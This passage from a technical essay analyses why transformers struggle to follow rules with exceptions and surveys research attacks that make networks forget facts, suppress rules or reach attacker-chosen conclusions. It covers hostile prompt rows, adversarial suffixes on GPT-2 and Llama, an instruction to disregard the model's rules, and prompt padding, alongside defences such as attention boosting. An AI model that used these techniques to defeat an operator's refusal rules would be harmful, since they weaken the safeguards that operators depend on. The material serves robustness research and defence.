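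With A = 2, no token gets more than about 5.5 per cent of the attention in a prompt of 1,001 tokens, or 0.55 per cent in one of 10,001. Changing a token before the last one may change the vector at its own position a lot, but it affects the other positions only through attention, so their vectors change by an amount proportional to 1/n. The feedforward networks can magnify this only by a constant factor, and the number of layers is also constant, so the final output changes by at most a constant divided by n.

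A network can still give the right answer under this bound, but with little confidence. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) built a two-layer transformer that computes parity correctly at every length. With one choice of its free constant, it gives the correct answer a probability of only about 50.004 per cent at length 100. They also found two ways around the bound. The first is layer normalization, a standard step that rescales each vector by its own spread and can magnify a tiny difference to any size. However, real software adds a small constant to the spread to avoid dividing by zero, and Hahn's bound then applies again. The second is to multiply the attention scores by log n, so that an important token gains weight as the text grows.

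Without the log n correction, a simple network for the first-bit function can fail on long texts. The network outputs the weighted majority of the tokens' values, and the first token has as much weight as, say, 100 ordinary tokens. The first token then determines the output when there are fewer than 100 others, but in a longer text the others can outweigh it. When Chiang and Cholak trained transformers on strings of 10 bits and tested them on strings of 1,000, the networks did hardly better than guessing. With the correction, they learned the task perfectly. If a rule depends on one "unless", an attacker could exploit the uncorrected design by padding the prompt. Whether large language models fail to follow their rules in this way would have to be measured.

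Hahn's bound is also the best theoretical argument that transformers are robust. It holds for every input and every replacement of a single token, so it covers an adversary's choices as well as random edits. Hahn presents it as an extension of earlier work on the adversarial robustness of attention. But the constant in the proof grows exponentially with the number of layers. For 32 layers with one attention head each, scores between −2 and 2, and feedforward networks that magnify nothing, the constant is about 10¹³¹, so the bound guarantees nothing for a prompt of any realistic length.

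Hahn's other main theorem comes closer to describing an attack. It concerns unique hard attention, where each position attends only to the highest-scoring token. For any such network and any small fraction, such as 1 per cent, an attacker could fix that share of a long enough input so that the fixed tokens capture the attention and the output depends on only a bounded number of the remaining tokens. The theorem does not show that such an attack works on real models, because they spread their attention more widely and the attacker would need to control the particular positions that the proof selects.

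### Sharp minima

These results leave open why transformers fail to learn parity even though some settings of their weights compute it. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, found an explanation in the shape of the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. They define sharpness as the average squared change in the network's output when someone shifts its weights by a tiny amount in a random direction. A solution in a sharp minimum works only at almost exactly the right weights. Their theorem states that for very small shifts and very long inputs,

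sharpness ≥ (average sensitivity) / 2n − (a term that shrinks exponentially with the network's width)

If the outputs are always +1 or −1, the factor of 2 disappears. Parity has average sensitivity n, so its sharpness is close to 1 in a wide network. The tiny shift is then as damaging as replacing every output with 0.

The proof relies on the way layer normalization magnifies small differences. A transformer can compute a highly sensitive function on long inputs only if its weights are large or this magnification is strong. Strong magnification requires the entries of the vector being normalized to be nearly equal, and a small random change to the weights usually spreads them apart.

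Hahn and Rofin tested the prediction by training transformers on inputs of 4 to 30 bits. For parity, sharpness rose steadily with length. For majority and the first bit, it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. As networks learned parity on 25 bits, their error fell to zero at the same moment as sharpness shot up.

The difficulty goes away if the network writes down the parity of the bits so far, because each new step then depends only on the previous result and the next bit. The sensitivity of each step therefore stays constant however long the input is, and in the experiments sharpness remained low even at lengths of around 300.

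The theorem barely constrains a rule with one exception. If the average sensitivity is at most 3, dividing it by 2n gives a bound that approaches zero as the text grows. Kövér and colleagues got a stronger result by examining the whole distribution of sensitivities instead of the average. They considered layer normalization without the small added constant, which gives transformers the most expressive power. For almost every setting of the weights, the network then has many inputs of sensitivity zero once the inputs are long enough. Parity and the first-bit function have no such inputs, so the weights that compute either of them at all lengths, with a fixed margin of confidence, occupy zero volume in the space of possible weights. This argument doesn't apply to majority, which has exponentially many inputs of sensitivity zero.

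Kövér and colleagues describe functions like parity and the first bit as provably unlearnable, which is stronger than what they proved. Their theorem concerns weights drawn at random, which is not how training sets them. The theorem also doesn't specify how long inputs must be for it to apply. In their own experiments, transformers reliably learned the first-bit function at moderate lengths but failed on parity. For a rule that depends on one word, the practical obstacle is therefore more likely to be what training favours.

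### A preference for simpler rules

Experiments show that training favours functions of low sensitivity. In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) trained transformers and LSTMs (an older design that reads one token at a time) on 1,000 strings of 40 bits with random labels. Both learned all the labels, but the transformers learned much less sensitive functions. This preference helped when the true rule depended on only a few bits. Transformers learned such rules almost perfectly even when 10 per cent of the training labels were wrong, while LSTMs memorised the errors.

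This preference makes a model more robust to random edits. If each bit flips independently with probability p, the chance that a function's value changes, averaged over all inputs, is at most p times its average sensitivity. *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions* (Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues, 2025) found that transformers are less sensitive to random token changes than several other architectures, in both vision and language tasks. Lower sensitivity correlated with better robustness, and training models to be less sensitive improved robustness further. These results are encouraging for typos and other accidental errors.

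But the same preference can also lead a model to a simpler rule without the exceptions. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on random functions of ten bits, using only some of the 1,024 possible inputs, and then tested them on all 1,024. The learned functions were less sensitive than the true ones, and the difference was larger when there were fewer training examples. A network that has seen few examples of an exception may therefore apply the general rule where the exception should hold. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, showed that transformers trained on natural language learn interactions among few tokens before those among many. The office rule requires the model to combine the client's file, the outside address, the consent and the possible "not", so a model could learn parts of it well before the whole.

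Errors in the training data make this worse. *Trapped by Simplicity* (Peters, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studies data in which the labels are correct but some input bits are wrong. Suppose a file may leave the firm only if four approvals are in place, all combinations of approvals are equally common, and each entry in the records is wrong 20 per cent of the time. When a record shows all four approvals, the chance that all four are real is 0.8⁴, or 41 per cent. The best prediction from these records is therefore always to refuse, even when all four approvals are in place. If the rule were instead to refuse only when four warning signs are present, the best prediction would be always to comply.

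Any learner that minimises its error on such data would make this mistake. To isolate the effect of the transformer's own bias toward simpler functions, Peters and colleagues constructed a function for which a much simpler alternative was about equally accurate on the noisy data. The transformers learned the simpler one. They could learn the true function with an extra training term that rewarded sensitivity, but only if the term's strength was within a narrow range. Transformers performed well despite noise on parity and majority functions of a few bits (an odd number, for majority), because the true function is also the best predictor from noisy inputs. They generally failed on randomly chosen functions of a few bits. Many of these effects required higher noise rates than natural data may contain, so they show how an exception can be lost but not how often this happens.

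Missing an exception, like missing a conclusion in a long chain, is a security problem only if it makes the model comply with a request it should refuse. For example, a model that misses the exception in "answer the user's questions unless they concern another client" will answer questions about another client.

### Averages and adversaries

Low average sensitivity does not protect a rule against someone who chooses the input. Consider the rule "refuse if any of 20 flags is present", where a flag might be a client's name or a confidentiality stamp. If there are no flags, adding any one of them changes the verdict, so the sensitivity is 20. If there is exactly one flag, only removing that flag changes the verdict, so the sensitivity is 1 at each of these 20 inputs. It is 0 at all the others. The average sensitivity is therefore

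(20 + 20 × 1) / 2²⁰ = 20 / 2¹⁹ ≈ 0.00004

If each flag flips at random with a probability of 1 per cent, the verdict changes in fewer than one case in two million, averaged over all combinations of flags. For an input with no flags, the same noise changes the verdict 18 per cent of the time. An adversary can change it every time by adding one flag, such as a confidentiality stamp hidden in a document to make the assistant refuse a legitimate request. An adversary can also disguise the only flag in a request, perhaps by misspelling the client's name, so that the model no longer recognises it.

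The average is so low because it gives every combination of flags the same weight, and almost all combinations contain several flags. Real requests mostly contain none, and the rule is most sensitive on those requests. Accuracy can mislead in a similar way. If each flag appears in one in 10,000 requests, a model that always complies is right about 99.8 per cent of the time.

This rule is also easy to compute. Hahn notes that a single attention head can recognise strings without any 0s by looking for a 0, and a head that looks for a flag would work in the same way. Neither the rule's depth nor its average sensitivity suggests that it is hard to follow, so if an attack succeeds, the cause is what the model has learned to recognise as a flag.

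Robustness to attack depends on whether the model's verdict changes in the same places as the rule's. If two prompts differ in one word and the rule gives them different verdicts but the model doesn't, or the reverse, the model is wrong about one of them. Average sensitivity measures how often a function's output changes, but not where. For example, the function that returns the first bit of its input and the function that returns the second both have an average sensitivity of 1, yet they disagree on half of all inputs.

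Language models can be insensitive to changes in their input on average and still react strongly to the wrong words. Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026), in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, measured the influence of each token in 256-token texts on GPT-2, Gemma and RoBERTa. Only 5 to 10 tokens had a large influence, and the first and last tokens consistently had the most. The decisive word of a rule, however, can appear anywhere. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) cites several studies in which small changes to a problem caused large swings in a model's reasoning, and attributes many such cases to shortcuts learned in training. To test whether a model follows a rule with an exception, a tester therefore needs pairs of prompts that differ only in the decisive word, and pairs that differ only in a word that should not matter.

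## A one-layer network that applies rules correctly and can be misled

Long chains of rules and parity are hard for a transformer that answers in a single pass, so its failures on them are weak evidence about attacks on easier rules. A better test is to attack a network that provably follows its rules. In *Logicbreaks*, Xue, Khare and colleagues (2025) set the weights of a one-layer transformer by hand so that it correctly applies any Horn rules in its prompt, up to a maximum length. They then showed that two extra rows at the end of the prompt can make it lose a fact, ignore a rule or reach a conclusion that the attacker chose.

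The network performs one round of forward chaining per pass. Each pass outputs all the statements derived so far, which become the input to the next pass. These intermediate outputs remove the depth limit on long chains, so running out of layers cannot explain the network's errors.

### Three properties of a correct round

Xue and colleagues call the set of statements known after a round the proof state. They define three properties that a sequence of proof states can have:

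- It is monotone if no statement ever disappears from one state to the next.
- It is maximal if, whenever one state contains all the conditions of a rule, the next state contains the rule's conclusion.
- It is sound if every statement that newly appears is the conclusion of a rule whose conditions were all in the previous state.

The office assistant has the rules A → B, B → C, D → E, and (C and E) → F, where F means "refuse". If it starts from the facts A and D, the correct next state is {A, B, D, E}. The state {B, D, E} would break only monotonicity, because A was dropped. {A, B, D} would break only maximality, because D → E should have added E. {A, B, D, E, F} would break only soundness, because F was added before C.

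A sequence has all three properties exactly when forward chaining produces it. Soundness ensures that the next state contains only what forward chaining would derive. Monotonicity keeps the old statements and maximality adds the conclusion of every rule that applies, so the next state contains all of what forward chaining would derive. Every wrong round therefore breaks at least one property, and Xue and colleagues designed one attack for each.

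### Building the network

Each row of the input is a rule, written as two lists of n bits, where n is the number of possible statements. The first list marks the conditions and the second marks the conclusions. With six statements, "C and E → F" becomes

001010 | 000001

A row that marks several conclusions is shorthand for several Horn rules. Facts are rules without conditions, so the facts A and D together become the row 000000 | 100100. Each row has 2n numbers, which is also the network's width. The network has one attention head, a feedforward part and no layer normalization.

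The last row always holds the current state s. Attention compares it with the conditions α of every row:

score = λ × (s − 1)·α

The vector s − 1 has a 0 for each known statement and a −1 for each unknown one, so the product is minus the number of unmet conditions. At the start, A → B scores 0 because A is known, B → C scores −λ, and (C and E) → F scores −2λ. Softmax gives equal weight to all rows that score 0 and very little to the rest. With λ = 10, a row with one unmet condition gets less than 0.00005 times the weight of an applicable row. A single head can therefore select all the applicable rules at once.

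The head then averages the conclusions of the selected rows, multiplies the average by a constant μ and adds the result to the current state. If m rows apply, each of them adds μ/m to the total of every statement it concludes. What the round requires is a logical OR, since a statement should be true if it was already true or if at least one applicable rule concludes it. The total is clearly above zero in exactly these cases, and the feedforward part clamps it back to a bit:

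- a total of 1/3 or less becomes 0
- a total of 2/3 or more becomes 1
- any total in between becomes 3 × total − 1

With μ = 6, the office example takes three passes:

| Pass | Rows that apply | Added per conclusion | Totals for A, B, C, D, E, F | New state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 3, 2, 0, 3, 2, 0 | A, B, D, E |
| 2 | 5 | 1.2 | 3.4, 3.4, 1.2, 3.4, 3.4, 0 | A, B, C, D, E |
| 3 | 7 | 0.86 | 3.57, 3.57, 2.71, 3.57, 3.57, 0.86 | A, B, C, D, E, F |

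The number of applicable rows grows partly because each written state stays in the prompt as a row with no conditions, so it always applies. In the third pass, F receives 6/7, or 0.86, which is above the threshold, so the assistant refuses.

The table also shows why the network has a maximum prompt length. As more rows apply, each row's conclusion gets less weight. With nine applicable rows, a conclusion supported by only one still gets exactly 2/3. With 18 it gets 1/3, and the clamp deletes it. A larger μ raises this limit but also magnifies the small weights of the inapplicable rows, so λ has to grow as well. Xue and colleagues therefore proved that for every maximum length, some network applies all rule sets correctly, provided the number of rules plus the number of rounds stays below that length, but they did not find one network that works at every length.

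### Cancelling a rule by hand

The sum can stand in for OR because valid conclusions are 0 or 1, which means that no row can lower a total. The attacks use rows with negative entries. To suppress the rule D → E, the attacker appends a row with the same condition and the opposite conclusion:

0 0 0 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 −1 0

A second appended row repeats the facts A and D, so that the last row still holds the current state. Five rows now apply in the first pass: A → B, D → E, the hostile row and two copies of the facts. Each adds 6/5 = 1.2 times its conclusions, which gives these totals:

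- A and D: 1 + 1.2 + 1.2 = 3.4
- B: 1.2
- E: 1.2 − 1.2 = 0

The new state is {A, B, D}. The hostile row stays in the prompt, so it cancels D → E in every later pass. C appears in the second pass, but E never does, so the rule that needs both C and E never applies. The state stops changing at {A, B, C, D}. If the assistant sends files unless its rules derive "refuse", it now sends this file.

More written steps would not help, because the hostile row applies at each step. The attack depends on D → E being the only applicable rule that concludes E. With a second such rule, six rows would apply, each would count for 6/6 = 1, and the total for E would be 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The theorem as printed mistakenly requires an applicable rule whose conclusion would not follow in one round, which is impossible. The argument works if the conclusion is not yet known.

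### Erased facts and inserted conclusions

To make the network drop a fact, the attacker adds a row with no conditions and a large negative number, −κ, in that fact's position. If the row targets A, the total for A in the first pass is 3.4 − 1.2κ. With κ = 3 this is −0.2, which the clamp turns into 0. Xue and colleagues call this fact amnesia.

In the office example, however, erasing A does not help the attacker. A → B applies in the same pass that erases A, so B is in the next state and F still follows in the third pass. The network violates monotonicity but still reaches the right result. Amnesia changes the outcome only if a later pass needs the missing statement. An attacker would do better to target E with the same kind of row, which would keep E from ever appearing.

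State coercion, the attack on soundness, lets the attacker set the whole state. The hostile row has +κ for every statement the attacker wants and −κ for all the others. If the target is F alone and κ = 3, F's total in the first pass is 3.6 and every other total is negative, so the new state is {F}. Here this only makes the assistant refuse without a reason. Under rules that derive "permitted", the same attack would produce a permission without a reason.

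Negative numbers in the conditions can also do damage. Suppose a row has −1 as its condition for C, which is unknown at the start. The score formula multiplies this −1 by another −1, so the row scores +10 instead of 0. It then has about 22,000 times the weight of any applicable rule, and the other rows have almost no effect on the average. If the row concludes nothing, this single −1 prevents every rule from adding anything.

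Xue and colleagues proved a related result for networks whose attention weights are less simply structured than the ones they set by hand. If one block of the matrix that produces the attention scores is invertible, then for any rule there is a hostile row that scores higher and so takes attention weight away from it. They consider invertibility a mild condition because trained attention matrices usually satisfy it.

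### Attacks on trained networks

Weights set by hand might be unusually fragile, so Xue and colleagues also trained networks of the same shape. They used the design of GPT-2, an early language model, reduced to one layer and one attention head. They switched off its position information but kept its layer normalization. They trained each network for 8,192 steps, with 512 problems per step.

Every problem had 32 rules, six of which followed a fixed pattern: A → B, A → C, A → D, B and C → E, C and D → F, E and F → G. The letters stood for different statements from problem to problem. The other 26 rules were random, except that each also required a statement H that never became true. The correct derivation from A takes three rounds. A prediction counted as correct only if all n bits were right. Networks with a width of at least 2n were consistently accurate over all three rounds, while narrower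 ones were less accurate. The width in the theorem is therefore close to what training needs in practice.

High accuracy on these problems is weak evidence that the networks learned forward chaining. All the problems share the same six-rule pattern, and the condition H marks the 26 rules that a network can safely ignore. Zhang and colleagues' SimpleLogic experiments showed that a network can do well by using statistical cues. Xue and colleagues accept that they have not shown that their networks learned a correct strategy. According to their research group's blog, DebugML, the theorem concerns capacity and does not guarantee that training finds the right weights.

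The attacks from the theory at first failed on the trained networks because layer normalization rescales each row, which removes most of the effect of a very large κ. Repeating the adversarial row many times worked instead, at least for two of the three attacks. An attack counted as successful only if all three states output by the network matched the sequence predicted by the theory. By this measure, the attack that makes the network forget A and the one that suppresses the rule "C and D → F" both reached high success rates over 16,384 problems. Adding more copies did not always raise the success rate, but it usually raised the share of problems on which the network made at least one error.

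State coercion did not transfer, however often the experimenters repeated the row. The copies drowned out the rules and facts and made the network's outputs for different prompts increasingly similar, but they did not steer the network to the state the attacker wanted.

Xue and colleagues then used an optimiser to search for attacks. For a given prompt, they looked for two rows of arbitrary real numbers that would make the network produce a chosen wrong sequence over three rounds. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

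| Number of statements | Forgotten fact | Suppressed rule | Coerced state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 100 | 100 | 76 |
| 48 | 100 | 100 | 74 |
| 32 | 100 | 100 | 77 |
| 16 | 99 | 100 | 57 |

The trained networks are therefore also open to coercion, although the formula from the theory does not achieve it. Coercion is probably harder because the attacker has to control every statement at once instead of one fact or rule.

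The optimised rows partly resembled the theoretical ones. In the amnesia attacks on 64 statements, the entries for the targeted facts averaged 0.77 in size, compared with 0.11 for the others. Entries in the coercion rows averaged 3.89 in size, compared with 0.05 in the rest of the prompt. In the suppression attacks, attention on the targeted rule fell from 0.29 to 0.16. This suggests that the optimiser succeeded at least partly by drawing attention away from the rule, and not only by cancelling its conclusion.

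### Why the correctness theorem still holds

The theorem guarantees correct inference when every row consists of 0s and 1s. The hostile rows contain other numbers, so the attacks can succeed without contradicting the theorem. In the terms defined earlier, the rules are computable on valid inputs, but the attacks show that the network is not robust on a larger set of inputs.

The complexity of the task does not explain this weakness. In one round, the network has to compute whether each statement is already known or is the conclusion of a rule whose conditions are all met. A circuit can do this with a few levels of AND, OR and NOT gates, so a round is in AC0, well within what a transformer can compute. A circuit built from real OR gates would also be immune to the attacks, because its inputs cannot be −1. The circuit and the network compute the same function on valid inputs but respond differently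 to hostile rows, so no result about the function's complexity class could predict that difference.

One might still blame the architecture, since attention can only average. But a second layer would be enough to block these attacks, and the clamp from the original construction is all it needs. Suppose a new first layer has attention that adds nothing and a feedforward part that clamps every entry of every row. Negative numbers become 0 and large numbers become 1 before any rule applies. The row that cancelled D → E becomes

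000100 | 000000

which concludes nothing. The amnesia row becomes empty. The coercion row becomes an ordinary assertion of the target statements, which can add statements but cannot delete any. Entries between 1/3 and 2/3 may remain fractions, but they cannot be negative.

More depth therefore helps here because the extra layer checks the input, whereas with long chains it helps by performing more inference. Ordinary training does not favor learning this check, because the network's error on rows of 0s and 1s is the same with or without it. The check also requires a clear definition of a valid row. Xue and colleagues use negative entries as a simplifying assumption about language models, which turn tokens into vectors with both positive and negative entries. An attacker who can only type text cannot choose those vectors freely.

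### Allowing only valid rows

If the attacker can add only rows of 0s and 1s and the prompt stays within the length limit, the hand-built network applies the attacker's rows as correctly as the operator's. If the operator's rules derive "refuse", no valid row can remove it, because Horn rules never withdraw a conclusion. But the attacker can add a rule that leads from A to "permitted", and the network will correctly derive "permitted" when A holds.

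If attackers can add valid rules, it is safer to have the rules derive "refuse", because added rules cannot undo that conclusion. This reverses the earlier advice about long chains, which was to refuse by default and have the rules derive "permitted". An operator who faces both long chains and added rules can accept facts from users but not rules, although users can still lie about the facts. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up that shares two authors with *Logicbreaks*, proves that the hand-built network applies the operator's rules correctly when users supply only facts.

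The length limit needs enforcing too, because valid rows can dilute the operator's rules. If a user adds 15 copies of the harmless rule A → A, 18 rows apply in the first pass. B and E then receive only 6/18 = 1/3 each, so the clamp sets both to 0 and the derivation never starts. This attack uses no negative numbers, but it makes the prompt longer than a network with μ = 6 can handle.

The same problem affects graph neural networks, which process linked items by combining information from each item's neighbours. *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks* (Morris and Horrocks, 2025) studies networks that average over neighbours and have no negative weights. Even these are not monotone, because adding a neighbour that lacks a property lowers the average for that property. Morris and Horrocks considered a broad class of rules whose conclusions should still hold when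 any new information is added. They proved that if such a network always obeys a rule of this class, it also obeys simpler rules that cover it. The simpler rules check an item's own properties and whether it has neighbours of certain kinds, but ignore the neighbours' properties. The proof adds more and more irrelevant neighbours until the relevant ones barely affect the average.

Restricting the inputs guarantees less for a trained network, because it may have negative weights that make a valid row contribute negatively. The optimiser in the *Logicbreaks* experiments could use any real numbers, so its success rates do not show whether valid rows would have been enough. Negative weights are a problem in graph networks, whose inputs are already bits. *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules* (2024) examined trained networks that add up their neighbours' information.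 It found that, without restrictions on training, no rule in Datalog, a language of Horn rules with variables, was sound for them. For every such rule, the network would fail to draw the rule's conclusion on some dataset. Clamping the weights more strongly produced more sound rules but reduced accuracy. The loss of accuracy depends on the design, however, since the averaging networks of Morris and Horrocks did about as well or better on standard benchmarks when their weights could not be negative.

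### Limiting how much a row can count

A limit on the size of the entries does little without a limit on the number of rows. Suppose every entry must lie between −1 and 1. The row that cancels D → E already satisfies this. To erase A, the attacker can replace the single entry of −3 with three rows that each contain −1. Seven rows then apply, and the total for A is

1 + (6/7) × (2 − 3) = 0.14

which the clamp turns into 0. Guardieiro and colleagues prove that the lower bounds on the strength an attack needs apply to the sum of the hostile entries, whether they stand in one row or in many. This fits what happened in the trained networks, where layer normalization weakened large entries and repetition made up for it.

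The network could also combine the rows by taking their maximum instead of an average. Then a −1 could not cancel a 1, and harmless rows could not dilute it. *On the Correspondence Between Monotonic Max-Sum GNNs and Datalog* (2023) shows that every graph network that combines each node's neighbours by maximum or sum, and meets certain monotonicity conditions, is equivalent to a set of Datalog rules extended with inequalities. On every dataset, applying the network gives the same result as applying the rules for one round. Standard language models use softmax averages, so the result does not cover them.

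A gentler change would keep the average but make it less sensitive to extreme values. *ProTransformer* (2024) points out that the attention average is the solution of a least-squares problem, which outlying tokens influence disproportionately, and proposes robust estimators instead. But when a network applies rules, the decisive evidence is often an outlier. In the first pass of the unattacked example, three rows apply and only D → E has a 1 for the statement E. The median of 0, 1 and 0 is 0, so a network that used the median would ignore the rule even without an attack.

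Guardieiro and colleagues propose giving the operator's rules more weight by adding a constant B to their attention scores. Each applicable rule from the operator then has e^B times the weight of any other applicable row. In the office example, setting B = 2.5 raises the number of hostile rows with a −1 needed to cancel D → E from one to 11. They also tested the idea on the small trained networks from *Logicbreaks*. As B increased, it took more copies of the hostile row to make a network forget a fact or suppress a rule, and the outputs for different prompts became alike more slowly. Without an attack, accuracy fell only from 99.6 to 99.3 per cent at B = 2.5.

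The boost also weakens everything else in the prompt. With μ = 6, B = 2.5 and the same five applicable rows, a row that does not come from the operator adds only 0.22 to its conclusions. This is below the threshold, so a legitimate user rule would have no effect. A larger μ would restore the rule's effect but strengthen hostile rows by the same factor.

The formulas of Guardieiro and colleagues imply that this trade-off is unavoidable for two of the attacks. For the user's rules to take effect, their condition requires μ to grow with the boost. Under that condition, their lower bound on the entry needed to erase a fact or insert a conclusion never exceeds 1, however large B is. This is expected for insertion, because a row with a 1 is an ordinary assertion, and a network that accepts assertions from users will accept false ones. An operator's rule is still protected against cancellation,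 because the hostile entry must still grow roughly as e^B.

Even this protection assumes that all applicable rows have the same score before the boost. A hostile row with a negative condition can score 10, and a boost of 2.5 for the operator's rules then makes little difference. The optimised attacks on the trained networks also drew attention away from the targeted rule, and the proofs about boosting do not cover this effect.

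## Whether language models lose rules in the same way

The attacks on the one-layer network add rows of numbers that ordinary text may never produce. Language models read words and have many layers. Xue and colleagues therefore also attacked language models whose prompts stated the rules in English, and compared the failures with those of the small network. Other researchers have since tested the comparison by changing something inside a model and observing whether an attack still works.

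### Recipes as rules

The main experiments used crafting recipes from the video game Minecraft. A prompt lists some recipes and the player's items, and the model has to write down everything the player can make. In one example, a sheep gives wool, wool gives string, a log gives a stick, and string and a stick together give a fishing rod. The office assistant's four rules have the same pattern, with "refuse" in place of the fishing rod.

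Xue and colleagues trained three copies of GPT-2, which has 12 layers, on recipes that needed at most one, three or five steps. All three answered more than 85 per cent of the test prompts correctly. The models write a sentence for each step, so no single pass has to work through a whole chain.

Each failure of the one-layer network has a counterpart here. With fact amnesia, the model leaves out the step that makes an intermediate item, such as wool, but completes the others. With rule suppression, it leaves out the step from wool to string and everything that depends on it. With state coercion, it begins its answer with a false recipe that the attacker chose. An automated search looked for suffixes that caused these failures, and the table gives the percentage of 100 attacks that succeeded. The laxer measure checks only that the steps are missing, while an exact success also requires the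 rest of the answer to be right.

| Longest chain | Forgotten fact, exact | Forgotten fact, lax | Suppressed rule, exact | Suppressed rule, lax | Coerced state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | – | – | 29 | 46 | 100 |
| 3 steps | 14 | 37 | 23 | 33 | 100 |
| 5 steps | 21 | 45 | 11 | 21 | 100 |

All three failures therefore occur in a language model, but their order of difficulty is reversed. Coercion was the hardest attack on the small trained networks, where it had to control every statement. On GPT-2, it only had to make the answer begin with one fixed sentence. A coercion suffix also only had to work on one prompt, whereas the searches for the other two attacks sought a single suffix that worked on five. So coercion's 100 per cent success rate does not show that GPT-2 is especially weak against false conclusions.

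### Why longer chains were harder to attack

The attacks' rate of exact success at suppressing a rule fell from 29 to 23 to 11 per cent as the chains grew longer. If the attacks worked by exhausting the network's depth, longer chains should have been easier to break. The overall fall is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, although the drop from 29 to 23 could be.

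Errors elsewhere in the answer account for only a small part of the fall in the exact rate, even though longer answers contain more steps that have to be correct. The lax rate, which requires only the right omissions, also fell, from 46 to 21 per cent. Of the answers with the right omissions, 63, 70 and 52 per cent were also right everywhere else (the exact rate divided by the lax rate). The lax measure may itself be harder to meet on long chains, because more steps depend on the suppressed rule and have to be omitted too.

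Other explanations are possible. The search had the same budget for every model but had to force a longer answer from the models with longer chains. The models also differed in training, and training on long chains may have made the five-step model apply each rule more reliably. Separating these effects would require attacking a single model on chains of different lengths.

The forgotten facts do not show the same trend. Exact success for them rose from 14 to 21 per cent, a difference small enough to be chance. The experiment therefore does not support the idea that longer chains make a model easier to attack. However, it is a weak test of the depth limit because the models wrote out their steps, and a model that had to answer immediately might behave differently.

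### Words in the suffix

The theory predicts that a hostile row will have large entries for the statements it targets. Xue and colleagues looked for a counterpart in text by measuring the share of words for the targeted items that appeared in successful suffixes. The share was about two thirds for forgotten facts and between 53 and 57 per cent for coerced states. They consider it unlikely that a random search would find so many of these words, because GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. However, they had restricted the search to tokens from the recipe data, which makes such matches much more likely.

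When they replaced the matching words with "and", only 2 to 10 per cent of the coercion attacks and about a quarter of the amnesia attacks still worked. The words clearly matter, but damage to any other part of an optimised suffix might also have stopped it from working.

For coerced states, the match fits the theory fairly well, because the suffix names the items the attacker wants. It fits less well for forgotten facts, because erasing wool requires a negative entry in the row, and a suffix that mentions wool looks more like a positive one. A simpler explanation is that the search was for a suffix that would make the model begin its answer with "I have Wool", and language models are more likely to write a word that has just appeared in the prompt.

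### Attention to the suppressed rule

In GPT-2, as in the small networks, the attacks drew attention away from the rule they suppressed. The table shows the average attention weight on that rule over 100 successful attacks, without and with the suffix.

| Layer | 1 step | 3 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 → 0.24 | 0.69 → 0.24 | 0.50 → 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.06 → 0.04 | 0.14 → 0.10 | 0.05 → 0.05 |
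| 6 | 0.95 → 0.30 | 1.00 → 0.29 | 0.88 → 0.08 |
| 7 | 0.91 → 0.25 | 0.91 → 0.25 | 0.78 → 0.07 |
| 8 | 0.95 → 0.32 | 0.95 → 0.18 | 0.97 → 0.08 |
| 12 | 0.57 → 0.28 | 0.61 → 0.31 | 0.36 → 0.17 |

The drop is large, especially in layers 6 to 8, but the measurement does not show whether the lost attention caused the failure. Each figure is the highest weight that any attention head gave to any token of the rule during up to 256 generation steps. In a normal answer, the model at some point writes the reasoning step that uses the rule, and its attention to the rule probably peaks there. A successfully attacked answer lacks that step, so the maximum could fall as a result of the failure even if the attack worked in some other way. The experimenters also compared the attacked prompts with prompts that had no suffix, so the results do not show how much attention a harmless suffix of the same length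 would have taken from the rule.

A smaller test used two larger models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, without extra training. Each of its 15 prompts contained a rule, such as to answer any question about sweet potatoes with a fixed sentence. The experimenters tried the automated search on five of the prompts, and it failed on four. A handwritten sentence telling the model to disregard its instructions stopped it from following the rule on all 15. In Llama 3, attention to the rule again fell in most layers, for example from 0.98 to 0.44 in layer 16.

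These rules take only one step, so a lack of depth cannot explain why the models broke them. The one-layer network is not a close parallel either, because no valid row can mean "disregard the rule above". Llama received two conflicting instructions and followed the later one, which is a different failure from miscalculating what a set of rules implies.

Xue and colleagues also checked whether language models store facts in a form like the theory's bits. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's internal vectors, to recover which items the player could make. The probes worked well, though less so in shallower layers and with more items to recover. When the prompt contained an adversarial suffix, the probes tended to recover the attacker's set of items. But the researchers took the vectors after the model had finished writing, when its own text already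 listed the items, so the probes may have recovered the items from that list rather than from the reasoning that produced it.

Xue and colleagues call the connection between their theory and large models only correlational. They also say that the theory cannot directly express rules with "for all" or "there exists". For a firm with 500 clients, the rule "no client's file may leave without that client's consent" would have to be written in the theory as 500 separate rules. The experiments cover only rules stated in the prompt, not those that a model learned in safety training.

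### Giving a rule more attention

If a rule fails because it loses attention, restoring the attention should help. Guardieiro and colleagues tested this by boosting Llama 3's attention to every instruction token in all heads and layers. The model's success at adopting a persona rose from 86 to 92.5 per cent, and at expressing an emotion from 69 to 88 per cent. Its success at question answering did not change, and on instructions about toxicity it fell from 64 to 62 per cent, which is within the margin of error. These results show that attention affects how strongly an instruction influences the model's output, but no adversary was trying to override the instructions.

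*Seeing No Evil* (2026) increased the attention that a model that reads both images and text gave to its system prompt, which cut an attack's success rate from 88 to 26 per cent. This is good evidence that attention matters to the attack, but it doesn't quite prove that the attack worked by removing attention, because a boost can also make an instruction stronger than it was before the attack.

### Trained rules and the request that triggers them

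A trained rule exists only in the weights, so an attack cannot draw attention away from it. The attack can, however, draw attention away from the request that should trigger the rule. The model would then retain the rule "if the request is harmful, refuse" but fail to detect that the request is harmful, which would resemble fact amnesia more than rule suppression.

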